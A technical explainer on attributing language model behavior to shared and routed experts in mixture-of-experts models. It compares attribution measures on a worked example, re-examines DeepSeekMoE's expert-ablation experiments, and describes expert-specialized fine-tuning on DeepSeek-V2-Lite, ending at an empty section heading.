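# Shared experts, fine-grained experts and the attribution of language model behavior

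## How shared and routed experts add up to one output, and how a share of it is measured

A mixture-of-experts language model is a neural network that stores far more parameters than it uses to process any one token (a word or a fragment of a word). Most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Experts that run only when the router selects them are called routed experts. Many recent models also have shared experts, which process every token whatever the router selects.

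Attribution means assigning a share of a model's output or behavior to particular parameters. Anyone who wants to audit a model, or to correct one fault without disturbing the rest, needs some form of it. In a model with shared and routed experts, every token passes through the shared experts, and a router picks which of the others also process it. Attribution must then determine which parameters produced a given output. Because the layer adds the experts' outputs together, we can ask how much each expert contributed to the sum. Researchers measure this contribution in several ways, which can give different results for the same token.

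### One token's path through a layer

A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector, rescaling it to a standard size, and multiplies it by a matrix with one column for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each possible next token a score, called its logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

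A feed-forward network first expands the vector into a longer list of intermediate values, its neurons, and then maps the neurons back to a vector of the original size. For an input $x$, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write the common version as

$$h = \mathrm{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x, \qquad E(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,h,$$

where Swish is a smooth switching function and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such networks in place of one. An expert in this sense belongs to a single layer, and expert 12 of one layer has no special connection with expert 12 of the next. The word has a second use that invites confusion: in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on its current models, the Chinese company DeepSeek also applies it to whole models that it trains on mathematics or coding and then merges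 into one.

The router has one learned vector for each routed expert. It takes the dot product of the token's vector with each of these and converts the results into affinities, positive numbers that measure how well the token and expert match. It then keeps the $K$ experts with the highest affinities, which is called top-$K$ selection. Each selected expert receives a gate value, the weight by which the layer multiplies the expert's output. Every other routed expert has a gate value of zero, and the model skips its computation.

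With $u$ for the token's vector after attention, $S$ for the number of shared experts and $\mathcal{T}$ for the set of selected routed experts, the output of the layer is

$$h_{\text{out}} = u + \sum_{j=1}^{S} E^{\text{shared}}_j(u) + \sum_{i\in\mathcal{T}} g_i\,E_i(u).$$

The first term is the residual, which is the unchanged input vector. The shared experts' outputs follow, and then the outputs of the selected routed experts, each multiplied by its gate value $g_i$. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced DeepSeek's design with essentially this formula. In that design, shared experts hold common knowledge so that the routed experts need not each learn it. The paper credits an earlier prototype of the shared expert to Rajbhandari and colleagues, who arrived at it for engineering reasons. Setting $S$ to zero gives the older kind of layer, which has only routed experts.

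In this formula the shared experts have no gate value, so they enter the sum at full strength. The strength of the routed experts depends on the developer's conventions. Dai and colleagues apply a softmax, which makes the affinities of all routed experts sum to one, and use the selected affinities unchanged as gate values. The layer in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) instead rescales the selected values to sum to one before adding the shared expert. If the two selected experts have affinities of 0.14 and 0.06, rescaling turns these into gate values of 0.7 and 0.3, which makes the routed part of the sum five times as large. Training can compensate by making the experts' outputs larger or smaller, so a gate value alone doesn't show how much an expert contributes relative to the shared part.

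A router can also select experts by one score and weight them by another. In Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the router selects experts by affinity plus a correction specific to each expert, but computes the gate values from the affinities alone, according to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a study of how to run the model efficiently. An expert with an affinity of 0.3 and a correction of 0.2 would be selected ahead of one with an affinity of 0.4 and no correction, but its output would then get the smaller weight that corresponds to 0.3.

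*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) tested this additive structure numerically in two mixture-of-experts models of the Granite family. The vector after a layer matched the vector before it plus the scaled updates to about one part in ten million. The paper's method for dense models, which have a single feed-forward network per layer, compares that network's neurons on two related inputs. This does not always work in a routed layer, because the two inputs may go to different experts, and then there is no common set of neurons to compare.

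### Cutting experts into smaller ones

Dai and colleagues combined shared experts with fine-grained segmentation. A conventional layer has $N$ experts and selects $K$ of them. Segmentation divides each expert into $m$ smaller ones, each with $1/m$ of the original neurons, and the layer then selects $mK$ of the $mN$ experts. The total parameter count of the experts and the computation per token stay the same, but the number of possible combinations grows. With 16 experts and 2 selected, there are 120 combinations. Dividing each expert into four gives 64 experts with 8 selected, and 4,426,165,368 combinations.

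Splitting an expert into smaller ones does not by itself change what it computes. The last step in a feed-forward network is a sum over neurons, so if the neurons are split into four groups, the outputs of the groups add up to the original output. The model changes because the router can now select one group without the other three, and because training takes place with that freedom. Shared experts, by contrast, always run together. Kimi K3 has two per layer, and the implementation in *GC-MoE K3* joins them into a single network of double width with the same output. Exchanging neurons between the two would not affect the model, so the boundary between them is unlikely to mark a division of labor.

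When a developer turns $K_s$ of the small experts into shared ones, $mN-K_s$ routed experts remain, and the router selects $mK-K_s$ of them. In the example above, one shared expert leaves 63 routed experts, and the router selects 7 of them.

Segmentation is different from routing sparsity, which is measured by dividing the number of routed experts selected per token by the number available. A lower ratio means sparser routing. Cutting every expert into four and selecting four times as many leaves the ratio unchanged, since 8 out of 64 is the same fraction as 2 out of 16. Commercial models have moved towards smaller experts and a smaller selected fraction at the same time, so a comparison between an old model and a new one mixes the two changes.

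Smaller experts could make attribution easier or harder. A small expert that handles few kinds of token may be closer to monosemantic (responding to a single concept), whereas a large one is polysemantic (responding to several unrelated concepts). But more experts then contribute to each output, and a behavior that one large expert would have produced may be spread over several small ones that produce it only together.

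The division between shared and routed experts has a further difficulty, which no choice of size removes: the same function can have more than one division. Suppose the gate values sum to one, and the shared expert computes some function $c(u)$ among other things. Take $c$ out of the shared expert and add it to every routed expert. The routed part becomes

$$\sum_{i\in\mathcal{T}} g_i\,\bigl(E_i(u)+c(u)\bigr) = \sum_{i\in\mathcal{T}} g_i\,E_i(u) + c(u),$$

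and the output of the layer is unchanged, provided that every routed expert has room for the extra function. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) treats the question in a more general setting, where the router divides the possible inputs into regions. A purely routed model can match one with a shared expert if its experts are rich enough, and what the shared expert changes is the target of learning: each routed expert then has to learn only what the shared one leaves over. So observing a model's behavior cannot settle how much of it belongs to the shared part. One has to measure the weights that a particular training run produced.

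### Four measures, and one token on which they disagree

A made-up layer can show how the measures differ. Its vectors have two coordinates. The target token, whose logit we are measuring, has direction $(1,0)$, so only the first coordinate contributes to that logit. One shared expert outputs $(0.2, 4)$. The router has selected routed expert A, with output $(1,0)$ and gate value 0.7, and routed expert B, with output $(4,0)$ and gate value 0.3. The example omits normalization and assumes that the incoming residual is zero.

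**Selection frequency and gate value.** The measure that needs the least computation is how often the router selects an expert on some body of text, or the expert's average gate value there, since the router already computes selections and gate values. These measures show which inputs go to which experts, and in the example the gate value ranks A above B, but they do not show what an expert does with its input. Herbst and colleagues point out that a selected expert's output may still be close to zero. Design choices also affect the counts. Dai and colleagues penalize uneven selection during training so that no expert goes unused, and this penalty partly determines how often each expert is selected. In the first three layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed hash function assigns experts by the identity of the input token, so selection counts there reflect the hash function and the vocabulary of the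 text.

This measure cannot link a shared expert to any particular kind of text, because the expert's selection frequency is 100 percent on every text and, in DeepSeek's design, its weight is always one. Studies of routing therefore set shared experts aside. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026), for example, compares the sets of experts that a router selects with alternative sets, and keeps DeepSeek's two shared experts fixed outside all of them. This design suits a question about routing, but even strong evidence of specialized routing does not show how much of the output the routed experts account for.

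An expert's **contribution norm**, $g_i\lVert E_i(u)\rVert$, is the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream after multiplication by its gate value. In DeepSeek's design, a shared expert's gate value is one, so the norms of shared and routed experts can be compared directly. Herbst and colleagues use the norm to find the passages on which a routed expert is most active, scoring each passage by the expert's largest contribution to any token in it. In the example, the shared expert has the largest norm, 4.00, followed by B with 1.2 and A with 0.7.

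A norm ignores direction, and almost all of the shared expert's vector points in a direction that contributes nothing to the target token. Norms also can't be read as percentages of the output, because they don't add up to the output's norm. The three norms sum to 5.9, while the summed vector $(2.1, 4)$ has a norm of only 4.52. In a real layer, two experts may write large, nearly opposite vectors whose combined effect is close to zero.

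**Direct logit attribution** takes the dot product of the vector an expert adds and the direction of a given next token. This estimates how far the expert raised or lowered that token's score. B now comes first with $0.3\times4=1.2$, followed by A with 0.7 and the shared expert with 0.2. These contributions total 2.1, so they do divide into shares: 57 percent for B, 33 for A and 10 for the shared expert. The same method can estimate an expert's effect on a feature inside the model, using the feature's direction instead of a token's. Researchers can obtain that direction from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned features.

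The measure depends on the token chosen. If a rival token has the direction $(0,1)$, the shared expert adds 4 to the rival and 0.2 to the target. An analyst who looked only at the target would record mild support from the shared expert and miss that it did the most to put the rival ahead. Normalization also complicates the measure, because it divides every contribution by the size of the whole sum. If the example's final vector is rescaled to length one, the target scores 0.46 with the shared expert present and 1.0 without it. Herbst and colleagues replace the normalization with a linear approximation around the final vector, which makes contributions approximately additive again.

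A larger limitation is that the dot product measures only an expert's direct effect on the output and omits whatever later layers do with its vector. A later layer might, for example, use the shared expert's 4 in the second coordinate to raise the target's score sharply. The earlier an expert's layer, the more of its effect can pass through later layers in this way. Relatedly, Herbst and colleagues treat projections of early layers onto the vocabulary as noisy because the vectors there are still far from the form of an output.

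The remaining method, ablation, is to remove a component or set its output to zero, run the model again and measure what changes. Because the later layers run again too, the result includes the component's indirect effects through them. Ablation can also measure effects on any behavior that can be scored, such as accuracy on a set of questions, whereas direct logit attribution needs a particular token.

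For routed experts, the result of an ablation depends on what happens to the vacant place, so the figure means little without that information. Suppose the researcher zeroes A and leaves B's gate value at 0.3. The target's score falls from 2.1 to 1.4, which agrees with the direct attribution and makes A look helpful. But if the layer rescales the remaining gate values to sum to one, B's rises to 1 and the score doubles from 2.1 to 4.2, which makes A look harmful. The researcher can also let the router select the next-ranked expert, which tests whether another expert can replace A.

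A shared expert has no substitute. Removing it changes the vector of every token, so the later layers receive inputs unlike any they received in training. If the model collapses after this ablation, that shows it depends on the shared expert being present, but not that the expert stored the knowledge the model then failed to produce, because removing a vector that is merely large and constant could have much the same effect.

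Ablation also reveals interaction, the part of a joint effect that no component produces alone. Suppose the example also has a neuron in a later layer that fires only when the first coordinate exceeds 2. The full sum is 2.1, so it fires. Removing the shared expert lowers the coordinate to 1.9, removing A lowers it to 1.4, and removing B lowers it to 0.9, so the neuron stops firing each time. Each ablation therefore attributes the whole effect to one expert, and the shares add up to 300 percent, even though no expert could have made the neuron fire by itself. Ablating only the shared part, or only the routed part, cannot distinguish this case from one in which the removed part produced the whole effect alone, but removing each separately and then both together can.

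### What newer architectures change

Two leading open model families of 2026 have modified the plain residual sum. DeepSeek-V4 keeps four parallel streams for each token. A layer reads a weighted mixture of the four, computes its update as usual, and writes the update into each stream with a separate weight. Another matrix mixes the streams with one another. The layer still sums its experts' outputs, but direct logit attribution has to follow that sum through all the later mixing weights, which depend on the input. This may be easier than it sounds. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) gives the first detailed measurements, covering the weights at all 86 sublayers of the smaller V4 model, and describes the mixing as "near-identity", meaning that each stream passes through mostly unchanged.

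Kimi K3 departs further from the simple sum. Its 93 layers form eight blocks. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that before each attention or expert computation, the model assigns weights to at most nine vectors: the current block's running total, summaries of the completed blocks, and the original input. If an expert writes a long vector early on and a later layer gives that whole block almost no weight, the norm of the expert's contribution when it was written would overstate its part in the result.

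The distinction between shared and routed parameters is also less clear in K3, because every token passes through two matrices on the routed path, just as it passes through the shared experts. The first matrix compresses the full vector of 7,168 numbers to 3,584 for all the routed experts, and the second maps their results back to full width. Anyone who ablates "the routed part" has to specify whether that includes these matrices.

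### Shared and routed experts in current models

Published counts of active experts differ in whether they include the shared ones. For Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives 10 routed experts and 1 shared expert active out of 512, or 2.1 percent. Counting only the routed experts gives 2.0 percent. The share of active parameters is higher, at 4.3 percent, because attention and other common components process every token.

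The number of shared experts is a poor measure of their weight in the computation. A layer of DeepSeek-V4 Pro, the larger V4 model, has 385 experts of equal size. Only one is shared, but it is always among the seven that process a given token. In Kimi K3, a shared expert works at full width and has twice the parameters of a routed one, so the two shared experts hold a fifth of the expert parameters used for each token, not counting the two common matrices. Shared experts made up a larger part of the computation in older models, on which researchers have done many of the experiments. *Beyond Task-Agnostic* (2026) lists 2 shared and 6 selected routed experts for DeepSeekMoE 16B, and 4 of each for Qwen1.5-MoE. Results from those models may overstate how much of a current model's computation runs through its shared experts.

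Not every developer uses shared experts. According to Li (2026), *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, Alibaba dropped the shared expert in Qwen3 and instead balanced the load over large batches of text so that common abilities would form among the routed experts. Alibaba brought the shared expert back in Qwen3.5. *What Broke & Why* attributes the return to a steadier router and a common baseline of knowledge, but presents no experiment that isolates either effect. The two mixture-of-experts models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), another open release, follow DeepSeek's design and use both shared and routed experts.

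The DeepSeek-V4 figures below come from DeepSeek's report, and the Kimi K3 figures come from Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. The Qwen figures come from outside researchers. For Qwen3, the sources are Li for the larger model and Herbst and colleagues for the smaller. For Qwen3.5, they are *What Broke & Why* for the larger model and *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) for the smaller. Routing sparsity is the number of selected routed experts divided by the total number of routed experts.

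| Model | Shared experts per layer | Routed experts per layer | Routed experts selected per token | Routing sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 | 384 | 6 | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1 | 256 | 6 | 2.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 2 | 896 | 16 | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 1 | 512 | 10 | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 1 | 256 | 8 | 3.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0 | 128 | 8 | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0 | 128 | 8 | 6.3% |

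## DeepSeekMoE 2B: switching off the shared expert and the top routed experts

Dai and colleagues introduced the DeepSeekMoE design in January 2024 and tested its division of labor between shared and routed experts on a model with 2 billion parameters. They switched off some of the experts and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Its predictions became much worse without the shared expert, and they concluded that this expert held essential knowledge that the routed experts lacked. Other numbers in the same paper support a weaker conclusion.

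### Two faults and an earlier prototype

Mixture-of-experts models of the time typically had 8 or 16 large experts in a layer and selected one or two of them for each token. Dai and colleagues argued that this design had two problems. With so few experts, each one receives many kinds of tokens and has to store unrelated knowledge in the same parameters, which they called knowledge hybridity. Different kinds of tokens also need some of the same knowledge, so several experts each learn their own copy of it, which they called knowledge redundancy. They proposed fine-grained segmentation to address hybridity and the shared expert to address redundancy.

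Both faults would also make attribution harder. A hybrid expert is polysemantic, so the fact that the router selected it is weak evidence of what it contributed. Ablation can mislead when several experts hold the same knowledge, because removing one of them may change nothing. A design that fixed both faults should therefore make a model's behavior easier to attribute to particular experts. But Dai and colleagues inferred specialization from changes in the model's overall performance, without examining what any individual expert responds to.

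*DeepSeekMoE* credits the prototype of its shared expert to Rajbhandari, Li and colleagues (2022) at Microsoft. In *DeepSpeed-MoE*, they wanted the accuracy of sending each token to two experts without the extra traffic between processors. They guessed that the second expert helps by correcting the first one's output, in which case the first could be the same for every token and only the second would have to vary. They compared a layer that selects two experts with one that sends every token through a shared network and one selected expert. On a model with a 350-million-parameter base and 32 experts, the two designs reached about the same validation loss, but the one with the shared network trained more than 10 percent faster. *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) traces the shared experts of DeepSeekMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE to this design.

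This comparison matters for attribution because the two models predicted text about equally well, although one ran half of each token's expert computation through a fixed network and the other ran none of it that way. Good performance evidently does not require any particular division between shared and routed parameters.

### Why splitting an expert changes nothing until training

The fact that splitting an expert leaves its output unchanged can be written as an identity, which also shows the condition it depends on. Write $h_n(x)$ for the value of neuron $n$ in an expert and $w_n$ for the vector that this neuron writes when its value is one. Divide the neurons into $m$ blocks, $B_1$ to $B_m$, and treat each block as a small expert $E_p$. If every block receives the original gate value $g$, then

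$$g\,E(x)=g\sum_{n} h_n(x)\,w_n=\sum_{p=1}^{m} g\,E_p(x),\qquad E_p(x)=\sum_{n\in B_p}h_n(x)\,w_n,$$

for any assignment of neurons to blocks. *MoEfication* uses this freedom on ordinary dense networks: *MoEfication* (2021) describes a method that reorders the neurons, which leaves the output unchanged, and then cuts the network into equal groups of neurons that tend to be active together.

*Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023) takes the same algebra to its limit by rewriting a whole mixture-of-experts layer as one sum over single neurons, in which the gate value scales the vector each neuron writes. Seen this way, an expert is a set of neurons that have to accept the same gate value. Segmentation makes those sets smaller, and it matters because it replaces the common factor $g$ with a separate $g_p$ for each block:

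$$\sum_{p=1}^{m} g_p\,E_p(x).$$

Suppose half of an expert's neurons are useful for computer code and the other half for French. A conventional layer runs both halves on every token routed to that expert. After segmentation makes each half a separate expert, the router can assign a gate value of 0.3 to the code half and leave out the French half, and training can then update each half using only the tokens routed to it.

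The router can select 8 of 64 small experts in 4.4 billion ways, only 120 of which keep the original experts whole. If one of the 64 becomes a shared expert, the router selects 7 of the other 63, which cuts the number of combinations to an eighth, or 553,270,671. These counts don't show how many of the combinations a trained router uses, or whether they differ in any way a person could describe.

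The gate values of a coarse model and a fine-grained one are not on the same scale. *DualSparse-MoE* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) showed this by splitting each expert of trained models into $P$ pieces. Copying an expert's router vector $P$ times gives all its pieces the same score, so the router selects them together. But the softmax now divides a total of one among $P$ times as many experts, so each gate value shrinks to $1/P$, and so does the output of the layer. Multiplying the experts' output weights by $P$ restores the original function exactly. When each expert is split into four, a gate value of 0.05 can mean as much as 0.2 did before the split.

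Cai and colleagues also measured the benefit of separate gates. They split the 8 experts of Mixtral-8×7B into 16 and then into 32, selecting 4 of the 16 and 8 of the 32 instead of the original 2 of 8, and fine-tuned all three versions. The versions compute the same function at the start. During training, the signal that adjusts each router vector depends on the output of its own piece, so the copies of a router vector diverge. The split models reached clearly lower loss, and the version with 32 experts also gained 0.59 percent in accuracy on other tasks. So the router does use its freedom to treat the pieces differently, but these results don't show whether the pieces are easier to understand.

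### The model and its baselines

Dai and colleagues ran their tests on a model with nine layers, trained on 100 billion tokens of mostly English and Chinese text. Each layer has 1 shared expert and 63 routed experts, each a quarter the size of a standard feed-forward network. The router selects 7 routed experts for each token, so a token passes through 8 experts per layer, which together are the size of two standard networks.

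The main measure is loss on the Pile, a large collection of text. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token, so lower is better. The most important baseline is GShard, an older design with 16 full-size routed experts, of which it selects 2. GShard has the same number of total and active parameters as DeepSeekMoE. A larger version, GShard×1.5, has experts 1.5 times as large.

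The table lists the Pile losses that Dai and colleagues report. Active expert size is the expert computation per token per layer, measured in units of one standard feed-forward network.

| Model | Shared experts | Routed experts (selected) | Active expert size | Pile loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 0.2B parameters | – | – | 1 | 2.060 |
| GShard | 0 | 16 (2) | 2 | 1.867 |
| GShard×1.5 | 0 | 16 (2) | 3 | 1.808 |
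| DeepSeekMoE | 1 | 63 (7) | 2 | 1.808 |
| DeepSeekMoE, 2 shared | 2 | 62 (6) | 2 | 1.806 |
| DeepSeekMoE, 4 shared | 4 | 60 (4) | 2 | 1.811 |
| Dense×16 | 16 (full size) | 0 | 16 | 1.806 |
| DeepSeekMoE, shared expert switched off after training | 0 | 63 (8) | 2 | 2.414 |

DeepSeekMoE matched the performance of GShard×1.5 with two thirds as many active expert parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that the models answered without reference documents, it scored 16.6 percent, compared with 10.2 percent for GShard.

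### Switching off the shared expert

To test the shared expert, Dai and colleagues disabled it in the trained model and let the router select eight experts instead of seven to keep the amount of computation the same. The loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token fell by about 45 percent. They concluded that the shared expert captures "fundamental and essential knowledge" that the routed experts lack, and that routed experts cannot replace it.

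The size of the increase is a reason to doubt that it reflects only missing knowledge. The altered model still had 63 of every 64 expert parameters, yet its loss was higher than the 2.060 reached by a dense model with a tenth of its parameters. Missing knowledge could account for some of this, but so could the unfamiliar inputs that later layers receive without the shared expert's output. Those inputs may also cause the layers' routers to send tokens to the wrong experts. The resulting errors can build up over nine layers, and the loss includes their combined effect.

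A comparison with GShard suggests how much of the damage might come from this disruption. GShard was trained without a shared expert, and its loss is 1.867, only 0.059 above DeepSeekMoE's. Switching off DeepSeekMoE's shared expert after training raises the loss by 0.606, about ten times as much. GShard also lacks fine-grained experts, so the increase from training without a shared expert is probably even smaller than 0.059. Routed experts can therefore make up for nearly all of a shared expert's contribution if they are trained without one from the start. The word "irreplaceable" applies to the shared expert in this trained model, not to the kind of knowledge it holds.

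The replacement expert used as much computation as the shared expert but had a smaller weight. The layer adds the shared expert's output at full weight, whereas it multiplies the output of the replacement, which the router ranked eighth, by that expert's affinity. Because the affinities of all 63 routed experts sum to one, the eighth largest can't exceed 1/8. If the router had no preference, every gate value would be 1/63, or 0.016, and the seven selected experts would have a combined weight of 0.11. Longer output vectors may have offset these small weights, but Dai and colleagues do not report contribution norms, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the layer's output was lost with the shared expert.

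Two further experiments could separate these explanations. One would replace the shared expert's output with its average over many tokens, which would keep the constant part of the vector and remove only what varies with the token. The other would briefly train the altered model after the removal. A quick recovery to near 1.87 would suggest that most of the damage had been disruption, since a model can adapt to unfamiliar inputs with much less training than it needs to relearn lost knowledge.

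### One, two or four shared experts

Dai and colleagues also trained versions with 2 and 4 shared experts, keeping the total at 64 and the number that process each token at 8. The losses with 1, 2 and 4 shared experts were 1.808, 1.806 and 1.811. They considered these differences insignificant and chose one shared expert for every three selected routed ones when scaling up, which is why DeepSeekMoE 16B has 2 shared experts and selects 6 routed ones.

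The number of shared experts matters here only through their combined width. Kimi K3's two shared experts can run as one wider network, and so can any shared experts without gates, as Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*. Separate gates that depend on the input would keep the experts distinct. Qwen2-MoE computes a weight for its shared experts from the token, according to *Speed Always Wins* (2025), a survey of efficient architectures. DeepSeekMoE does not, so its three versions differ in how much of the expert computation is common to every token, which is an eighth, a quarter or a half.

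For attribution, this result is more informative than the jump to 2.414. Three models trained on the same data, with the same number of parameters, finished within 0.005 of one another, although the last had four times as much shared computation as the first. Dense×16 extends the range of shared computation further. It has as many expert parameters as the others but runs all of them on every token, so it has no routed part. It reached 1.806 but used much more computation. Dai and colleagues treat it as the upper bound for a mixture-of-experts model of this size, yet the version with two shared experts has the same loss. Differences in the third decimal place are probably too small to rank these models, particularly as the paper gives a single loss for each.

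Models with equal loss may still make different errors on different tokens, and each has its own weights. But any estimate of how much of the model's ability the shared part accounts for would have to change from one version to the next, while the ability itself hardly changes. Dai and colleagues switched off the shared expert only in the version with one shared expert. If they had switched off all four in the version with four, the damage might well have been greater, since half of the expert computation would have been removed. That result would have reflected the designer's choice of how many experts to share more than which knowledge is common.

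These runs also help separate two changes that happened together in the paper's other training comparisons, where the experts became finer and the shared part became smaller. Starting from GShard, Dai and colleagues first turned one of the 16 large experts into a shared one, which improved most of the benchmarks. They then split the experts into halves and quarters, always with a single shared expert, and performance kept rising. They credit the rise to finer segmentation. But the shared expert shrank along with the others, from half of the active expert parameters to a quarter and then an eighth, so the smaller shared part might have caused the improvement. The run with four shared experts makes this unlikely, because half of its active expert parameters are again shared and it still performs about as well as the run with one.

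### Masking the experts the router ranks highest

Dai and colleagues tested for redundancy by masking the routed experts with the highest scores for each token and having the router select the usual number from the rest. They masked up to a quarter of the experts, in steps of one sixteenth. They compared DeepSeekMoE with GShard×1.5 because the two models have the same loss when nothing is masked. DeepSeekMoE's loss rose more at the same masking ratios. They inferred that its routed experts are less redundant, so each is harder to replace.

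The comparison might be unfair because disabling the same ratio of all experts in both models does not disable the same ratio of the experts each would have selected. At one sixteenth, GShard×1.5 loses one of its two selected experts, or 50 percent, while DeepSeekMoE loses about 4 of its 63 routed experts, all from the seven it would have selected, or 57 percent. From two sixteenths onward, both models lose every expert they would have selected.

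The imbalance is therefore small, and it disappears if we count the shared expert, which is never masked. DeepSeekMoE runs eight experts of equal size on each token, so masking four of them removes half of its active expert parameters, the same share as in GShard×1.5. With two sixteenths of the routed experts masked, DeepSeekMoE keeps an eighth of its original active expert parameters and GShard×1.5 keeps none. DeepSeekMoE's performance fell more even though it didn't lose a larger share of these parameters, so the imbalance doesn't explain the result.

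The result is harder to interpret for single experts because even the mildest setting removes about four at once. The reported sensitivity would appear if these four each held unique knowledge, but also if they held little of interest separately and had learned to work as a group with the other three. In the second case, the effect is an interaction, and the experts would be no easier to interpret individually than the large experts they replaced. Removing experts one at a time and then in pairs would show which case holds.

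Gate values may also contribute to the difference. The experts that replace the masked ones have lower scores, so the total routed contribution shrinks unless the model rescales the gate values. It shrinks most in a model whose router puts most of its weight on a few top experts. If DeepSeekMoE's router concentrates weight more than GShard×1.5's does, masking could hurt DeepSeekMoE more even if its lower-ranked experts were good substitutes. Dai and colleagues do not report whether they rescaled the gate values after masking. GShard×1.5 also has 1.5 times the expert parameters, and the extra capacity might make its experts more redundant regardless of how finely they are divided.

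### Running the model on fewer routed experts

Dai and colleagues also dropped the lowest-ranked experts instead of masking the highest-ranked ones, reducing the number selected from seven to as few as three. With four selected, the loss was comparable to GShard's. The model then used 1.25 standard networks' worth of parameters per token in each layer, including the shared expert, against 2 for GShard. Dai and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that the model acquires knowledge more accurately and from fewer experts.

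Judging by GShard's loss of 1.867, dropping the three lowest-ranked of the seven routed experts raises the loss by about 0.06. Switching off the one shared expert, which is the same size as each of them, raises it roughly ten times as much. But the lowest-ranked experts also have the smallest gate values, so removing them changes the sum and disturbs the later layers the least. Part of the difference would therefore appear in any model whose gate values fall steeply with rank, regardless of how accurately it stored its knowledge.

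To avoid altering a finished model, Dai and colleagues then trained a new one from scratch with only 3 of the 63 routed experts selected for each token. It still outperformed GShard, despite having half as many active expert parameters. They found a similar result in models with roughly 140 billion parameters trained on 245 billion tokens. The full version, with 4 shared and 12 selected routed experts, reached a Pile loss of 1.876. A version with 2 shared and 6 selected routed experts reached 1.888, still well below the 1.961 of a GShard model of similar total size. Halving the number of experts used for each token raised the loss by only 0.012, and it left half as many expert contributions to consider when attributing an output.

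## DeepSeek-V2-Lite: training only the experts a task uses

Switching off an expert disturbs every later layer, which makes the damage hard to interpret. Training tests attribution differently and leaves all the model's parts in place. If a task's behavior lies in a few routed experts, updating only those experts should be enough to improve it. In *Let the Expert Stick to His Last*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran such a test on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a model with 15.7 billion parameters, using a method they called expert-specialized fine-tuning (ESFT). Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Their main aim was to reduce the resources this takes.

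### How ESFT selects experts

Each of the model's 26 mixture-of-experts layers has 2 shared experts and 64 routed experts, and the router selects 6 of the routed experts for each token. Wang and colleagues first checked that different tasks use different experts. They drew two separate samples of text from each of six tasks and listed the six most used routed experts in every layer for each sample. Two samples of the same task had nearly all six in common, while samples of different tasks had almost none in common.

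To prepare for training on a task, ESFT runs 32 passages of 4,096 tokens from the training data through the model and gives every routed expert a relevance score. There are two versions of the score. ESFT-Gate uses the expert's average gate value over all the tokens, counting zero wherever the router did not select it. ESFT-Token uses the expert's share of the router's selections. For $T$ tokens and $K$ selected experts per token, the score of expert $i$ is

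$$r_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\mathbb{1}(g_{i,t}>0)}{K},$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals one if the expert's gate value for token $t$ is above zero. Each token adds 1/6 to the scores of six experts, so the scores in a layer sum to one.

ESFT then ranks the experts in each layer by score and selects from the top until the scores add up to a cut-off $p$, which is 0.2 for ESFT-Token and 0.1 for ESFT-Gate. If the router used all 64 experts equally, reaching 0.2 would take 13. In most layers and tasks, ESFT selected only 5 to 15 percent of the experts. Training updates only these experts. The other routed experts, the shared experts, the routers, the attention modules and the embeddings (the vectors that represent the vocabulary) stay frozen, although the router can still send a token to any expert.

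With the cut-off $p$ at 0.2, the trained experts receive about a fifth of the selections, or a little over one of the six that each token gets in a layer. The rest go to frozen experts, so ESFT trains the experts a task uses most, but far from all the experts it uses.

### Results against full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation

Wang and colleagues trained the model on mathematics, Python code and four narrower tasks: turning spoken-style commands into structured data, summarizing customer service calls, predicting legal judgments, and translating Cherokee into English. They compared ESFT with full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, and with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original matrices and learns a small correction to each.

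Before training, the model averaged 33.6 on the eight benchmarks for these tasks. Full fine-tuning raised the average to 51.0, ESFT-Gate to 50.2, ESFT-Token to 49.4 and LoRA to 44.9. ESFT-Token achieved 91 percent of the gain from full fine-tuning while updating 1.4 billion parameters, or 9 percent of the total. LoRA updated far fewer parameters, but on mathematics it scored lower than ESFT even when Wang and colleagues made its corrections much larger.

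ESFT also reduced general ability less than LoRA or full fine-tuning did. The average score on seven benchmarks fell from 62.4 to 61.5 with ESFT-Token and 60.6 with ESFT-Gate, compared with 59.1 with LoRA and 58.8 with full fine-tuning. The difference was larger in models trained only on data from one of the four narrow tasks. Their average on mathematics and code fell from 40.5 to 31.5 after full fine-tuning and 28.1 after LoRA, but stayed above 39 after ESFT.

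One explanation for this is that ESFT updated only a few experts. Another is that it took smaller steps, since its learning rate was a third of the one for full fine-tuning and a tenth of the one for LoRA. Wang and colleagues chose each rate by a search, so the comparison is a fair test of how well the methods work in practice, but it does not isolate the effect of updating only a few experts.

### Training the shared experts instead

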